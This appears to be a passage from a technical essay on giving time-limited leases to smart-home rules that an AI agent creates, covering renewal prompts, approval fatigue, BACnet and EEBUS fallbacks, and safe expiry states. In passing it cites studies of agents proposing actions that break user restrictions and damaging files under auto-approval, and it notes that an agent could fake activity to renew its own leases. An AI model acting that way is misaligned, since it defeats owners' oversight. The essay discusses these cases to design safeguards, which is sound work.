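A lease of L days needs 1/L renewals per day, and each costs c for the prompt plus p·w for the risk of a lapse. When the need for a rule ends, it does so on average halfway through a term, so the rule runs for another L/2 days at a cost of h per day. Adding the two gives:

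Daily cost = (c + p·w)/L + λ·h·L/2

The first part falls as the lease gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

L* = √(2(c + p·w)/(λ·h))

Suppose a prompt takes half a minute, one renewal in 20 goes wrong and a lapse wastes 30 minutes. Then c + p·w is 2 minutes, and the prompt is only a quarter of that. If λ is 1/400, a rule that does little harm when unwanted, such as one that controls a lamp (h = 0.1 minutes a day), should have a lease of about 126 days. A rule that unlocks a door for a cleaner (h = 10) should have one of about 13 days.

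Because of the square root, making the harm 100 times greater shortens the lease only by a factor of 10. Under the rule that Parkinson and colleagues suggest, an operation with 100 times the weight would get one hundredth of the time. Their rule can be stricter because software requests the leases, whereas a person has to attend to a household's renewals. A home with 30 rules on 13-day leases would get more than two renewal prompts a day. With 126-day leases, it would get about one every four days.

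The estimates do not need to be precise. A lease twice or half as long as the best one is only 25% worse, and h would have to be wrong by a factor of four to put the lease that far off. Estimating h for a lock is still hard, because it has to be an average over the many days when an unwanted unlocking rule does no harm and the very few when it lets in a burglar. A lease also cannot undo what happens before it ends. Parkinson and colleagues make this point about data leaks, which can take seconds, and recommend forbidding irreversible operations or requiring approval each time.

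The formula works only when L is short compared with 1/λ, here 400 days. A rule that locks the side door at 11 pm does little harm once nobody wants it, so h might be 0.1, but an unnoticed lapse would leave the door unlocked all night. If that is as bad as losing five hours, c + p·w is 15.5 minutes and the formula gives 352 days, which is too close to 400 for the halfway assumption to hold. If needs end at random at a constant rate, an exact calculation gives about 307 days. For the 126-day lease, the exact answer is about 120 days, so the formula is accurate enough there.

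The example also shows why a platform should not give every rule for a device the same lease term. A rule that closes a lock may deserve a lease over 20 times as long as a rule that opens the same lock.

### Terms for the guest room

The model is for rules with no known end, but in the guest-room request the user said "until Sunday", so the simplest term for either rule is a date. The user can easily check a date, and the rule store can easily enforce it. But someone has to renew the leases if plans change, for example if the mother decides to stay until Wednesday.

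Ending a lease on an event can match the need more closely than ending it on a fixed date. Ideally, both rules would end when the mother goes home. But the platform would have to recognise when she has left, and if it relied on her phone's location, it could mistake a trip to the shops for her departure. It might also miss her departure if her phone's battery is flat, so the leases need an end date as a backstop. The user could still end both leases early by telling the agent that she has left.

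A third kind of term is a number of firings. A oneM2M subscription, which sends notifications when something changes, can expire after a set number of them. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives each agent's lease a budget of protected actions, and *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes an authorization record with both a period of validity and a number of uses. This combination would suit a plumber who needs to get in twice on Thursday. It would not suit the mother, because nobody knows how often she will go out. Ten unlocks might run out on Friday night, and if she used only seven and there was no end date, the other three would remain valid for anyone who had her phone. A count isn't useful for the heating rule, because the number of firings depends on how often something else changes the thermostat.

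Expiry after a period of disuse would never end the heating rule, because the nightly schedule keeps triggering it. It could end the door rule, but with a 14-day limit the phone could still open the door until 27 December. A one-day limit would prevent that, but it would lock the mother out if she spent a night with friends.

Both rules should therefore have a lease that ends on Sunday 13 December. The hour still has to be chosen, because "until Sunday" could mean that she leaves after lunch or late in the evening. For the heating rule, a few hours either way matter little. For the door rule, with h at 10 minutes a day, moving the end from 6 pm to midnight adds 2.5 minutes of expected harm. Midnight is still the safer choice, because if being locked out would waste an hour, the later time is better as long as the chance that she needs the door that evening is above about 4%.

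The two leases can also share a renewal prompt. Gray and Cheriton recommend that a workstation extend all its leases together, to send fewer messages. Because the provenance tags link both rules to the same request, the platform could ask once, "Is your mother still staying?", and let the user extend the heating rule, the door rule or both.

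## Renewal and periodic re-approval by people

Suppose the agent left "until Sunday" out of the leases as well as the rules. The platform had to choose a term and gave both rules 14-day leases, which run out on Monday 21 December, eight days after the mother's visit ends. A person or a program has to decide whether to extend the leases before they expire.

When software renews a lease without asking anyone, the renewal shows only that the software is still running. Re-approval requires a person's decision, so it can show that someone still wants the automation, if they read and understood the prompt. If they tapped "Keep" just to clear a notification, re-approval shows little more than automatic renewal does.

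### One re-approval, step by step

A re-approval of the heating rule could go like this:

1. The platform looks up the rule's owner in the inventory, here the user, and sends the prompt on Friday 18 December, three days before the lease ends.
2. The prompt shows the original request, copied from the provenance tag, and a plain description of the stored rule. It also shows how often the rule fired and what it changed, which the platform takes from its run-time traces and not from the agent's account.
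3. The owner can end the rule at once, keep it until a date they choose, change it, or pass the question to someone else in the household. There is no "keep forever" button, and the platform selects nothing in advance.
4. If the owner doesn't answer, the platform sends one reminder on Sunday. Swiping the prompt away counts as no answer.
5. If nobody has answered by the end of Monday, the lease expires. The platform disables the rule but keeps it, with its tag, and tells the owner what has stopped and how to restore it.
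6. The platform records who answered, when, and the content hash of the rule that the prompt described, which ties the approval to that version.

The prompt itself might read:

> **Do you still need the guest-room heating rule?**
>
> On 7 December you asked HouseHelper: "My mother is staying until Sunday. Keep the guest room at 22 °C and unlock the side door when her phone arrives." HouseHelper made this rule without an end date.
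>
> The rule sets the guest-room thermostat back to 22 °C whenever anyone or anything changes it.
>
> On each of the last 11 nights it cancelled the normal night setting of 17 °C. On Wednesday it also turned the heating back up after someone had turned it down by hand.
>
> If you do nothing, the rule will stop at midnight on Monday 21 December and the room will go back to its normal schedule.
>
> [End it now] [Keep it until…] [Change it] [Ask someone else]

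A user who doesn't answer a renewal request may have lost interest or may be on a long flight. If the heating rule lapses when the user still wants it, a guest has a cool room for an evening. Losing a rule that locks the door at night is much worse, so the platform should try to reach a second person before letting that rule lapse. Cases like this are part of the argument over whether automations should expire by default.

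### What the approver needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of an approval prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set earlier. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent then asks to send a harmless-looking file it built from the raw invoices.

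| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the one-statement summary is less certain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. These results support showing the original request and the rule's history, and they make a summary of the effect worth trying. The time is close to the half-minute assumed for a prompt in the term-length model. Even with the best version, volunteers approved about a quarter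 of the unsafe actions.

The approver also has to understand the rule, which may differ from what they remember asking for. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House*, Chan, Gharat and colleagues (2026) had 40 people describe household reminders to a chat assistant in everyday language. The assistant turned each description into a trigger, sometimes a complicated one, such as food being left in the microwave. Its first version handled 45.5% of the 233 reminders correctly, and a redesigned version reached 76.7% with ten new participants.

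That study covered how people write rules, not how they read them months later, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would spot a mismatch in a renewal prompt. But it shows why the prompt needs both the original request and a description of the rule as stored, since someone who saw only their own words could renew a rule that does something else.

A list of what the rule did may help more than either text, because the user doesn't need to understand triggers and conditions to read it. The user can see that the heating rule overrode a person on Wednesday without working out why. The list would also expose a conflict like the one between 22 °C and 18 °C, because each prompt would show an abnormally high number of firings.

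### Prompts that people stop reading

People who repeatedly see the same kind of prompt tend to approve it without reading it, and a homeowner with many leases to renew could start doing the same. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on warnings, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

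Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test with AI agents. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

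Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic screening, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than a homeowner asked about a door. But low stakes can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 290, the prompts did not make clear what a command would do. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the main alternative to prompting users in commercial agents is to have a second AI model review actions, but users may have little control over that model.

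Renewal prompts would be much rarer than these, perhaps one every few days, and people regain some of their attention after a break from a warning. But early in Anthropic's test, when testers had seen few prompts, they still missed the dangerous command five times out of six, so spacing prompts out will not help if people never learned to read them.

A long record of renewals is also poor evidence that a rule deserves less scrutiny. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A platform that made a rule permanent after five renewals might be relying on approvals given without careful review.

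### Access reviews in organisations

For years, companies have done something close to re-approval in access reviews, where a manager or system owner checks a list of who may use which system and removes access that people no longer need. Regulators require these reviews, but reviewers "only marginally revoke authorizations", according to Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), who blame the poor usability of the process.

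But a low removal rate may mean either that reviewers are approving everything unread or that there is little to remove. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends tracking the percentage of permissions that each review removes, and advises considering less frequent reviews when few permissions change. Reviewing less often is sensible if the list was correct but dangerous if nobody read it, and the percentage alone doesn't show which is true. A company could find out by planting a few obviously wrong permissions, as Anthropic did with its command, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

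Under the software company GitLab's *Access Review Procedure*, a security team runs the reviews, the owners of each system check the permissions, and managers help. The procedure excludes systems in the lowest tier of importance, although GitLab encourages their owners to check once a year for people who have left. A household has no security team, but the platform can organise the reviews as long as a person makes the decisions.

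People rarely review the access they have granted unless prompted. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, had 214 people install a browser extension that listed the outside apps with access to their Google accounts. 79% said they rarely or never reviewed such apps. After seeing the list, 95% wanted reminders to do so at least once a year. People tend to give virtuous answers in surveys, and those who want a reminder may not read it, but the responses suggest that few would object to a yearly one. The researchers suggest regular re-approval, perhaps yearly, or withdrawing access after disuse.

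### Systems that withdraw access after disuse

Android does the latter. Currently, if the user does not interact with an app for "a few months", a phone with Android 12 or later resets the app's permissions, stops its background jobs and blocks its push notifications, according to Android Developers' *App hibernation*. Phones with Android 6 to 11 only reset the permissions. Opening the app ends the hibernation, but the user has to grant the permissions again, and Android does not restore previously scheduled jobs. Android notifies the user which apps are hibernating and offers a way to open or delete them, according to the Android Open Source Project.

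A Google spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the company deliberately left "a few months" vague so that nobody could game an exact limit. Developer tools can still reveal the setting, and *Android 12*, a phone owner's blog post, puts it at about 90 days. A household lease would need an exact limit, because the owner has to know when the heating will stop.

Android does not count an app's own scheduled jobs and alarms as use, according to Android Developers, so an app cannot avoid hibernation merely by running. The heating rule's nightly runs should not count as use either. Android's definition has a gap, because it counts a connection from another app as use even if the user did nothing.

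Hibernation can also end a household rule by accident. If the platform detects the mother's arrivals through an app on her Android phone and she does not open it for a few months, Android may withdraw the app's access to her location, and the door rule stops working. That would be welcome in her case, but the same could happen to a family member who lives in the house. Developers can ask the user for an exemption, and Android lists communication with smart devices among the valid reasons.

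GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, can run scheduled workflows, which are jobs that start at set times, such as a nightly test of a program. If a public repository (a project's store of files) has no activity for 60 days, GitHub automatically disables its scheduled workflows, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. GitHub does not delete them, and its *Disabling and enabling a workflow* describes how to switch one back on with a button.

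The 60-day limit depends on activity in the repository, not on whether the schedule is useful. A valuable nightly job will therefore stop if its project is finished, and a pointless one can run for years if its project is busy. The equivalent in a home would be ending the door rule because nobody had edited any automation since October.

Adoptium, a project that distributes free versions of Java, ran into the first problem when GitHub disabled a workflow that was "key to our activities" without notifying the team. The team filed a bug report, fearing that this could affect a future release. Other users have automated the renewal with *Keepalive Workflow*, a tool that makes an empty change to the repository after 50 days without a real one, so that the schedule can run indefinitely. GitHub's rule then tests only whether the tool is working, and household leases would have the same weakness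 if an agent could generate the activity that renews them.

### Asking less often

*Grouping* puts related rules into one prompt. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Part of that gap must come from people disagreeing with plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. Still, grouping the rules from one request lets the owner think about a situation, such as the mother's visit, instead of a thermostat and a lock. Grouping by date would instead put the door rule among a dozen lamp rules, above a "keep all" button. The owner should therefore decide on the door separately, even when one prompt covers both rules.

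In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a problem with one form of review by level of risk. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

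The standing rules cut the prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the group using them blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw every prompt. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Selection explains some of this higher approval rate, because people who chose "never" did not see the prompts they would have refused, but it cannot explain why the group let more unwanted actions through overall. Perhaps people relaxed because they thought their rules were already protecting them. Yan also added participants to this group after the random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

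For leases, this suggests that the platform should set the risk levels, since owners who set their own will mostly choose to be asked. It also counts against the assumption that people automatically give each prompt more thought when there are fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies screening by risk as the only approach that promises both low fatigue and high security, but in May 2026 it found no product that used it. Anthropic's auto mode now comes close for programming, though it judges whether a command is dangerous and would not detect whether the mother has gone home.

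*Asking only when use has changed* suits the door rule well. The mother's phone arrives several times a day for a week and then not at all, so the platform could ask after a few quiet days. Balash and colleagues found that participants were 5.9 times more likely to keep an app's access if they had used the app recently. But the heating rule fires just as often after the visit as during it, so no change in use would prompt the platform to ask. A change in use is a good reason to ask early, but the lease still has to run out eventually if use stays the same.

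*Letting low-risk rules lapse quietly* removes the need to ask anyone about renewal. This works for a hall lamp, because its owner will notice the dark and can restore the rule. But Adoptium's workflow would also have counted as low-risk if risk meant only the harm of letting it run, so the test has to include what happens when the rule stops. "Quietly" should mean that the system doesn't ask the owner beforehand but does notify them afterwards. Android's notification is a reasonable model.

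### When the owner is not the right person to ask

Choosing who approves a renewal is harder in a rented home, where the landlord may own the hub but the tenant lives with its rules. The tenant should decide on rules that unlock their door or heat their bedroom. The landlord has a fair claim to decide on a rule that keeps the pipes from freezing, since the tenant might switch it off to save money. The tenant's approvals should expire when the tenancy ends, so that the next tenant doesn't inherit a rule that unlocks the door for a stranger.

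A guest often knows better than the user whether an automation is still needed. The mother could say on Saturday that she is staying until Wednesday. Letting her extend the heating, up to a limit the user has set, would do little harm. She should not be able to renew her own access to the door, but her reply could go to the user as a request. This also protects the user if someone else has her phone.

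Children can reasonably give an opinion on a bedtime light, and a platform might let a teenager renew rules for their own room. Rules for locks, heaters and cameras need an adult's approval. Google already limits its "Help me create" feature to adult administrators, but anyone who picks up a parent's unlocked tablet can answer a prompt on it, so renewing a door rule should require a PIN or a fingerprint.

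An owner may also be in hospital, have moved out or have died. Under GitHub's terms, removing someone from an organisation does not stop the scheduled workflows that run in their name, as long as their account is still active. In a home, the same approach would let a former partner who still has a login keep renewing a rule that opens the front door. The platform should ask only current household members to renew a lease, and each owner should name a deputy in advance. If the deputy does not answer either, the lease runs out, which could leave an empty house without its heating rule in January.

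## What equipment should do when a lease expires

Ending a rule does not undo what it has done. If a rule switches on a heater and the platform then deletes the rule, the heater stays on until something else switches it off. Deleting a rule that switches a heater off at 10 pm can be worse, because that rule may have been the only thing set to turn the heater off. A lease therefore has to specify both when the rule stops acting and what the device does afterwards.

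Some actions need no plan for when the lease expires. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of action. An instantaneous action, such as sending an email, is over at once. An extended action, such as brewing a pot of coffee, takes a few minutes and ends by itself. A sustained action, such as turning on a light or setting a thermostat, puts a device in a new state that lasts until another command changes it.

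Both guest-room rules take sustained actions. If their leases end at midnight on Sunday 13 December, the thermostat will still be set to 22 °C, and the side door may still be unlocked if the mother came in at 11:55 pm.

### Five outcomes

The platform has five options when a lease runs out, shown here for the heating rule:

- **Delete the rule.** The instruction disappears, perhaps along with its provenance tag. The thermostat stays at 22 °C.
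- **Disable the rule.** The rule stops acting but remains in the rule store with its tag. The thermostat still stays at 22 °C.
- **Hold the current state.** The platform deliberately leaves the thermostat at 22 °C.
- **Return to the earlier state.** The platform restores the setting from just before the rule first acted.
- **Go to a defined fallback state.** The platform puts the thermostat in a condition that someone chose in advance, such as "follow the normal schedule".

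Deleting and disabling affect only the rule, so the platform also needs a plan for the device. Without one, the device holds its current state. Industrial controls have the same default. In Beckhoff's building-control software, an engineer can set a fallback value for an input in case its connection fails. Otherwise, the input keeps its last valid value, according to the company's *BACnet objects and properties*. For the solar-plant controllers in meteocontrol's *blue'Log XM/XC*, the operator explicitly selects either "default value" or "hold last value" for when a meter fails.

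Holding the state does little harm in the guest room. The schedule turned the thermostat down to 17 °C on Sunday evening and the rule turned it back up to 22 °C, where it stays until the schedule's next change on Monday. A room without a schedule could stay at 22 °C all winter.

If equipment returns to its earlier state when a lease expires, that state may be out of date. When the agent created the rule on Monday morning, the thermostat might have been at a daytime setting of 19 °C, which is wrong for midnight on Sunday. If the side door was unlocked when the mother first arrived, restoring its earlier state would unlock it. A defined fallback avoids both mistakes, but someone has to choose it. The agent could propose one when it creates the rule, and the platform could show it in the draft next to the end date.

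Restoring an earlier version makes sense when the agent has edited a person's rule. If the agent moved the nightly locking of the side door from 11 pm to midnight for a visit, the lease should cover only that change, and the rule should go back to 11 pm when the lease expires. If the platform disabled the whole rule instead, nothing would lock the door at night.

### How BACnet returns control

Large buildings have dealt with this problem for decades, because several people and programs may command the same equipment. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician. BACnet, the building-control protocol, keeps their commands apart by giving a controllable value, such as a fan's on/off output, 16 slots. It calls these slots the priority array. They work as follows, according to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*:

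1. A person or program writes a value to one slot. Level 1, for manual life-safety commands, has the highest priority. Level 8 is for a human operator, and level 16 is the lowest and the default.
2. The device uses the value in the highest-priority slot that is not empty.
3. To release control, the person or program writes NULL, which means "empty", to the same slot.
4. The device then uses the next filled slot. If all 16 are empty, it uses a value called the relinquish default, which an engineer has set in advance.

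Suppose someone asks an agent to keep a meeting-room fan running for an event on Monday evening. The agent uses level 10, and the building's ordinary schedule uses level 16.

| Time | Event | Level 10 | Level 16 | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 07:00 | Schedule writes "on" | empty | on | on |
| Monday 12:00 | Agent writes "on" | on | on | on |
| Monday 18:00 | Schedule writes "off" | on | off | on |
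| Monday 21:00 | Lease ends; the rule store writes NULL at level 10 | empty | off | off |
| Tuesday 07:00 | Schedule writes "on" | empty | on | on |

Suppose that at 21:00 the rule store writes "off" at level 10 instead of NULL. The fan stops on Monday evening either way. But on Tuesday morning the room has no ventilation, because the "off" at level 10 is still in force and outranks the schedule's "on" at level 16. Writing NULL would have released control by withdrawing the earlier command. An agent told to "turn the fan off again after the meeting" could easily write "off", and a quick check that evening wouldn't reveal the mistake.

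If the schedule released level 16 at 18:00 instead of writing "off", the release at 21:00 would leave every slot empty and the fan would take its relinquish default. (Beckhoff's software shows this default as priority 17.) "Off" is a sensible default for this fan, but not for a heater that protects pipes.

A command stays in its slot in the priority array until something releases it, so the array does not provide a lease by itself. If the agent was supposed to write the NULL and its maker shuts down the service at 20:00, the fan runs all night, and longer if nothing else releases the command. The rule store or the fan's own controller should therefore release it. According to Chipkin, newer versions of BACnet can also record the source and time of each command, which would help an engineer find abandoned ones.

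Two rules that share a slot can also interfere. According to Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, the last command at a level overwrites any earlier one, and the first release clears the slot for every application. Suppose the agent has a second rule at level 10 that runs the same fan until Wednesday to clear paint fumes. When the meeting rule expires on Monday, its NULL also cancels the second rule's command. Chipkin recommends giving each application its own priority, but 16 levels are not enough for every rule an agent might write. The rule store should instead count the live leases on the fan and release level 10 only when the last one ends.

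Some values have no priority array, so a new command overwrites the old one, according to Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*. Many home devices work like this. A basic thermostat has one target temperature, so once the heating rule has written 22 °C, the thermostat has no stored 17 °C setting to return to. The home platform has to store the fallback and write it to the device when the lease ends.

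### Minimum run times

Stopping a machine the moment a lease expires can damage it. A compressor in a heat pump or refrigerator wears faster if it starts and stops in quick succession, so its controls normally enforce minimum on and off times.

BACnet, in which lower-numbered commands take precedence, reserves level 6 for keeping equipment on or off for a minimum time. In an example from WAGO, which makes building controllers, a command at level 1 raises window blinds, and the controller also writes "up" at level 6 and starts a five-minute timer. If someone releases level 1 after two minutes, level 6 keeps the blinds up for the other three, even if a command at level 7 would lower them. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) adds a delay for heavy equipment at level 7. An agent's command at level 10 ranks below both, so its lease can end at any time without cutting a machine's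 cycle short.

Home equipment often has similar protection. Kraft's *§14a EnWG compliance for HEMS systems* describes a home energy manager that may have to stop a car from charging when the grid operator limits the house's power. The manager then waits eight minutes before it lets charging resume. A smart plug may have no such protection, because it cuts the power to whatever is plugged in. A rule that works through a smart plug therefore needs its minimum times written into the lease.

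### Equipment that acts when a signal stops

If a hub crashes in the middle of a command, it can't send a release, so the device has to detect the loss of contact by itself. EEBUS, a communication standard for energy equipment, uses a heartbeat for this, a short message that a device sends regularly to show that it is still in contact. In Germany, a grid operator can limit the power of heat pumps, car chargers and solar systems through a control box in the building. VDE FNN (2026), a German technical body for electricity networks, has made EEBUS the minimum standard for the digital link between the box and the equipment.

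EEBus Initiative's *EEBus High-Level Test Specification Limitation of Power Production* (2024) sets out the rules for solar systems and other producers:

- The control box and the equipment each send a heartbeat at least every 60 seconds.
- A limit can have a duration. When it runs out, the equipment lifts the limit without waiting for a message.
- If no heartbeat arrives for 120 seconds, the equipment enters a failsafe state and applies a stored failsafe limit.
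- It stays in that state for a minimum time, which must be between 2 and 24 hours, unless the box sends a heartbeat and a new instruction first.
- After a restart, the equipment begins at the failsafe limit.

Suppose that at 12:00 the control box limits a solar system to 4 kW for one hour. If the heartbeats continue, the limit ends at 13:00 and the system can return to full power. But if the last heartbeat arrives at 12:20, the system enters the failsafe state at 12:22. If the minimum failsafe duration is two hours, the system stays at its failsafe limit until at least 14:22, more than an hour after the original limit would have ended.

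EEBUS thus treats a planned ending and a lost connection differently, and household leases should too. When the heating lease ends on Sunday, the guest room can go back to its schedule because the visit is over. A hub that fails on Wednesday is no evidence that the mother has left, so the thermostat should hold 22 °C until Sunday, if it can store the end date. (Leases that run out while a rule store is offline also complicate the owner's inventory.)

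VDE FNN explains that the control box sends the failsafe limit and its duration while the connection still works, because it cannot send them after the connection fails. A home platform should likewise store the fallback in the device when it creates the rule. According to VDE FNN, the equipment no longer has to keep to the limit once the failsafe period ends. But if the fault is on the owner's side, the owner must fix it immediately or permanently restrict the equipment to its minimum power, since otherwise they could escape a limit by unplugging a cable for two hours.

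For equipment that consumes power, the pkg.go.dev documentation for an EEBUS software library gives the same range of 2 to 24 hours. Bender's *EEBUS* (2025) gives it as 7,200 to 86,400 seconds in its car-charger settings. evcc's *Awatt Electronic HEMS PRO (EEBus)*, a setup guide for an energy manager, lists defaults of two hours and a 4.2 kW limit, which lets a car keep charging slowly.

Some home equipment reacts much faster. Home Assistant can set a failsafe on Keba car chargers, as its *Set failsafe* page describes. If a charger receives no new current setting within a chosen time of up to an hour, it switches to a fallback of between 6 and 63 amperes, or stops if the fallback is 0. The page's example uses 30 seconds and 6 amperes, and keeps the failsafe only until the charger restarts. A short power cut would therefore remove the protection unless the owner chose to store it permanently.

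A device can also enforce the end of a lease directly. In Matter, a common smart-home standard, the command that starts a car charger can include a stop time. The charger stores this time and should keep it through a power cut, so it can stop charging on schedule even if the hub and the agent aren't running. But a null stop time enables charging permanently, according to Google. In BACnet, writing NULL gives up control, so software that translates between the two standards could turn a command to release control into permission to charge indefinitely.

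### Locks that open or stay shut

The right state for a lock depends on whether the greater danger is trapping someone or letting someone in. A *fail-safe* lock unlocks when it loses power, which protects people who need to get through the door in a fire. A *fail-secure* lock stays locked without power, which protects the building. People inside can usually still leave by turning a mechanical handle. Many home smart locks are neither, because their motor-driven bolt stays where it is when the battery dies.

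These terms apply when equipment loses power, but the end of a lease only removes permission. A platform should never end a lease by cutting power to the lock, because a fail-safe lock would then open. The side-door lock should keep its power and stop responding to the mother's phone. Anyone inside should still be able to leave, and the family's own keys and codes should still work.

The lease may also run out while the door is in use. If the mother arrives at 11:55 pm on Sunday and spends ten minutes bringing in shopping, locking the door at midnight would push the bolt out while the door is open. The platform should refuse new unlock requests from midnight but wait until the door is closed before locking it. This requires a door sensor. Without one, the platform could ask the user to check the door.

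### Rules that come in pairs

A rule that turns something on often depends on another rule to turn it off, and people tend to forget the second rule. Huang and Cakmak asked 42 people to program a thermostat to stay off unless the temperature outside fell below 40 °F. Thirty-three wrote the rule that turned the heating on, but only 6 of those also wrote one to turn it off. Asked about a rule that heats the house when it is snowing, 15 of the 42 thought the heating would stop by itself when the snow did. Some owners will probably also expect the heating to turn down when a lease expires.

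*Common Patterns in Block-Based Robot Programs* (2022) found similar mistakes in programs for small robots. Forgetting to switch off a motor or light was among the most frequent errors, and it always led to a failure. If the program was running on the robot itself, the only way to stop the robot was to switch it off completely.

Expiry can create the same fault in a complete pair of rules. Suppose an agent writes one rule that turns a bathroom heater on at 6 am and another that turns it off at 8 am, and both leases end at 7 am on Friday. The heater comes on at 6 that morning and no rule turns it off. Giving both rules the same end time makes this failure certain if that time falls between the switch-on and the switch-off.

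The rules that turn the heater on and off should share one lease but expire in a fixed order. The "on" rule should expire first, and the "off" rule should stay in force until it has run once more or the platform has confirmed that the heater is off. More generally, the rule that puts a device in its fallback state should expire last. For a refrigerator that a rule switches off for half an hour at peak prices, that is the "on" rule.

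*Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015) argues that a feature that turns a switch on should also include the logic to turn it off. An agent could easily follow this principle, and the platform could then renew, copy or end the feature as a unit. This helps only when the agent creates both parts together. The agent might write a rule that unlocks the side door but rely on the user's old rule to lock it, and nothing would connect the two rules.

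Software can find many automations that turn something on without anything to turn it off, but it cannot tell whether the user intended that. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, examined eight platforms in January 2019, including those of Amazon and Google, and found that none prevented this error. They classify it as an error that a platform could detect, but not prevent, automatically. A platform could at least check for it before a lease ends and ask the user, "After Friday, what will turn this heater off?"

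### Seven cases

The table applies these ideas to seven kinds of equipment. The fallbacks are proposals based on how the equipment normally works, and an installer's instructions or local fire rules take precedence.

| Equipment and rule | Safe fallback | Can the lease end mid-cycle? | Must someone get a warning first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guest-room heater:** keep the room at 22 °C | The normal schedule | Yes, if the heating system enforces its own minimum times | No, a notice afterwards is enough |
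| **Side door:** unlock for the mother's phone | Locked from outside, with free exit from inside | Yes for new unlocking, but the bolt waits until the door closes | Yes, because the mother could be locked out |
| **Frost protection:** turn on a heater when a pipe gets close to freezing | The thermostat's own frost setting | No, unless that setting is already active | Yes, and someone must confirm that the setting works |
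| **Sump pump:** pump water out of a basement pit when a sensor gets wet | Powered, under the control of the pump's own float switch | No, the pump should finish emptying the pit | Yes, and someone must test the float switch |
| **Medicine refrigerator:** switch off for half an hour at peak prices | Powered, with its own thermostat in control | Only if the power comes back on immediately | Yes, if anyone relies on the rule for temperature alerts |
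| **Car charger:** charge at full power overnight | A low current, such as 6 amperes | Yes, the charger can reduce the current at any time | Yes, if the car might not be ready in the morning |
| **Smoke ventilation:** open vents or run fans during a fire | Control by the building's fire system | Never during an alarm | Yes, the person responsible for fire safety |

Switching off every device when its lease expires would suit the guest-room heater fairly well, but it would be dangerous for the pipes, the basement, the medicines and the smoke vents. Many medicines, including unopened insulin, have to stay between 2 and 8 °C, so if the refrigerator's lease ends at 5:15 pm, halfway through the half hour that the rule keeps it off, the platform must turn it back on before disabling the rule.

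Smoke ventilation has no single safe setting. Opening a vent can let smoke out of a stairwell, but running an ordinary ventilation fan may spread smoke to other rooms. In a BACnet building, the fire system can command the fan at priority level 2, automatic life safety. While it does, an agent's command at level 10 has no effect. A home platform without priorities lacks this protection, so an agent there should not control smoke vents. The agent could still have a rule that sends a message when the alarm sounds.

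### When silent expiry is itself the hazard

A protective rule, unlike one for a hall lamp, can expire without anyone noticing because it does nothing most of the time. For example, a rule that sends an alert when the medicine refrigerator rises above 8 °C sends no messages while the temperature is fine, so the owner might not notice that it has expired until the insulin has spoiled.

The best solution is to build the protection into the equipment and use the automation only for extras. A float switch can start the sump pump without a hub, and the agent's rule can send the owner a message. The basement then won't flood just because the rule expires. But someone should test the float switch before relying on it, since it may have jammed if a smart plug has been controlling the pump for years.

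Sometimes an automation is the only protection. For example, a water valve may have no controls of its own and depend on a rule to close it when a sensor detects a leak. Such a rule needs a review date instead of a lease. From that date, the platform sends repeated prompts to check whether the rule is still useful, but the rule stays in force until someone switches it off or confirms that something else has taken over.

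The platform should also display the current state of any protection, because people miss notifications. KOSTAL's *Smart Grid power limitation* describes an energy meter that does this for its EEBUS connection. Its screen shows how long ago the last heartbeat arrived, the fallback limit and how long that limit applies. If contact has failed, the screen also shows that the fallback is in force. A home app could show "Leak alerts: off since 21 December" until someone responds.

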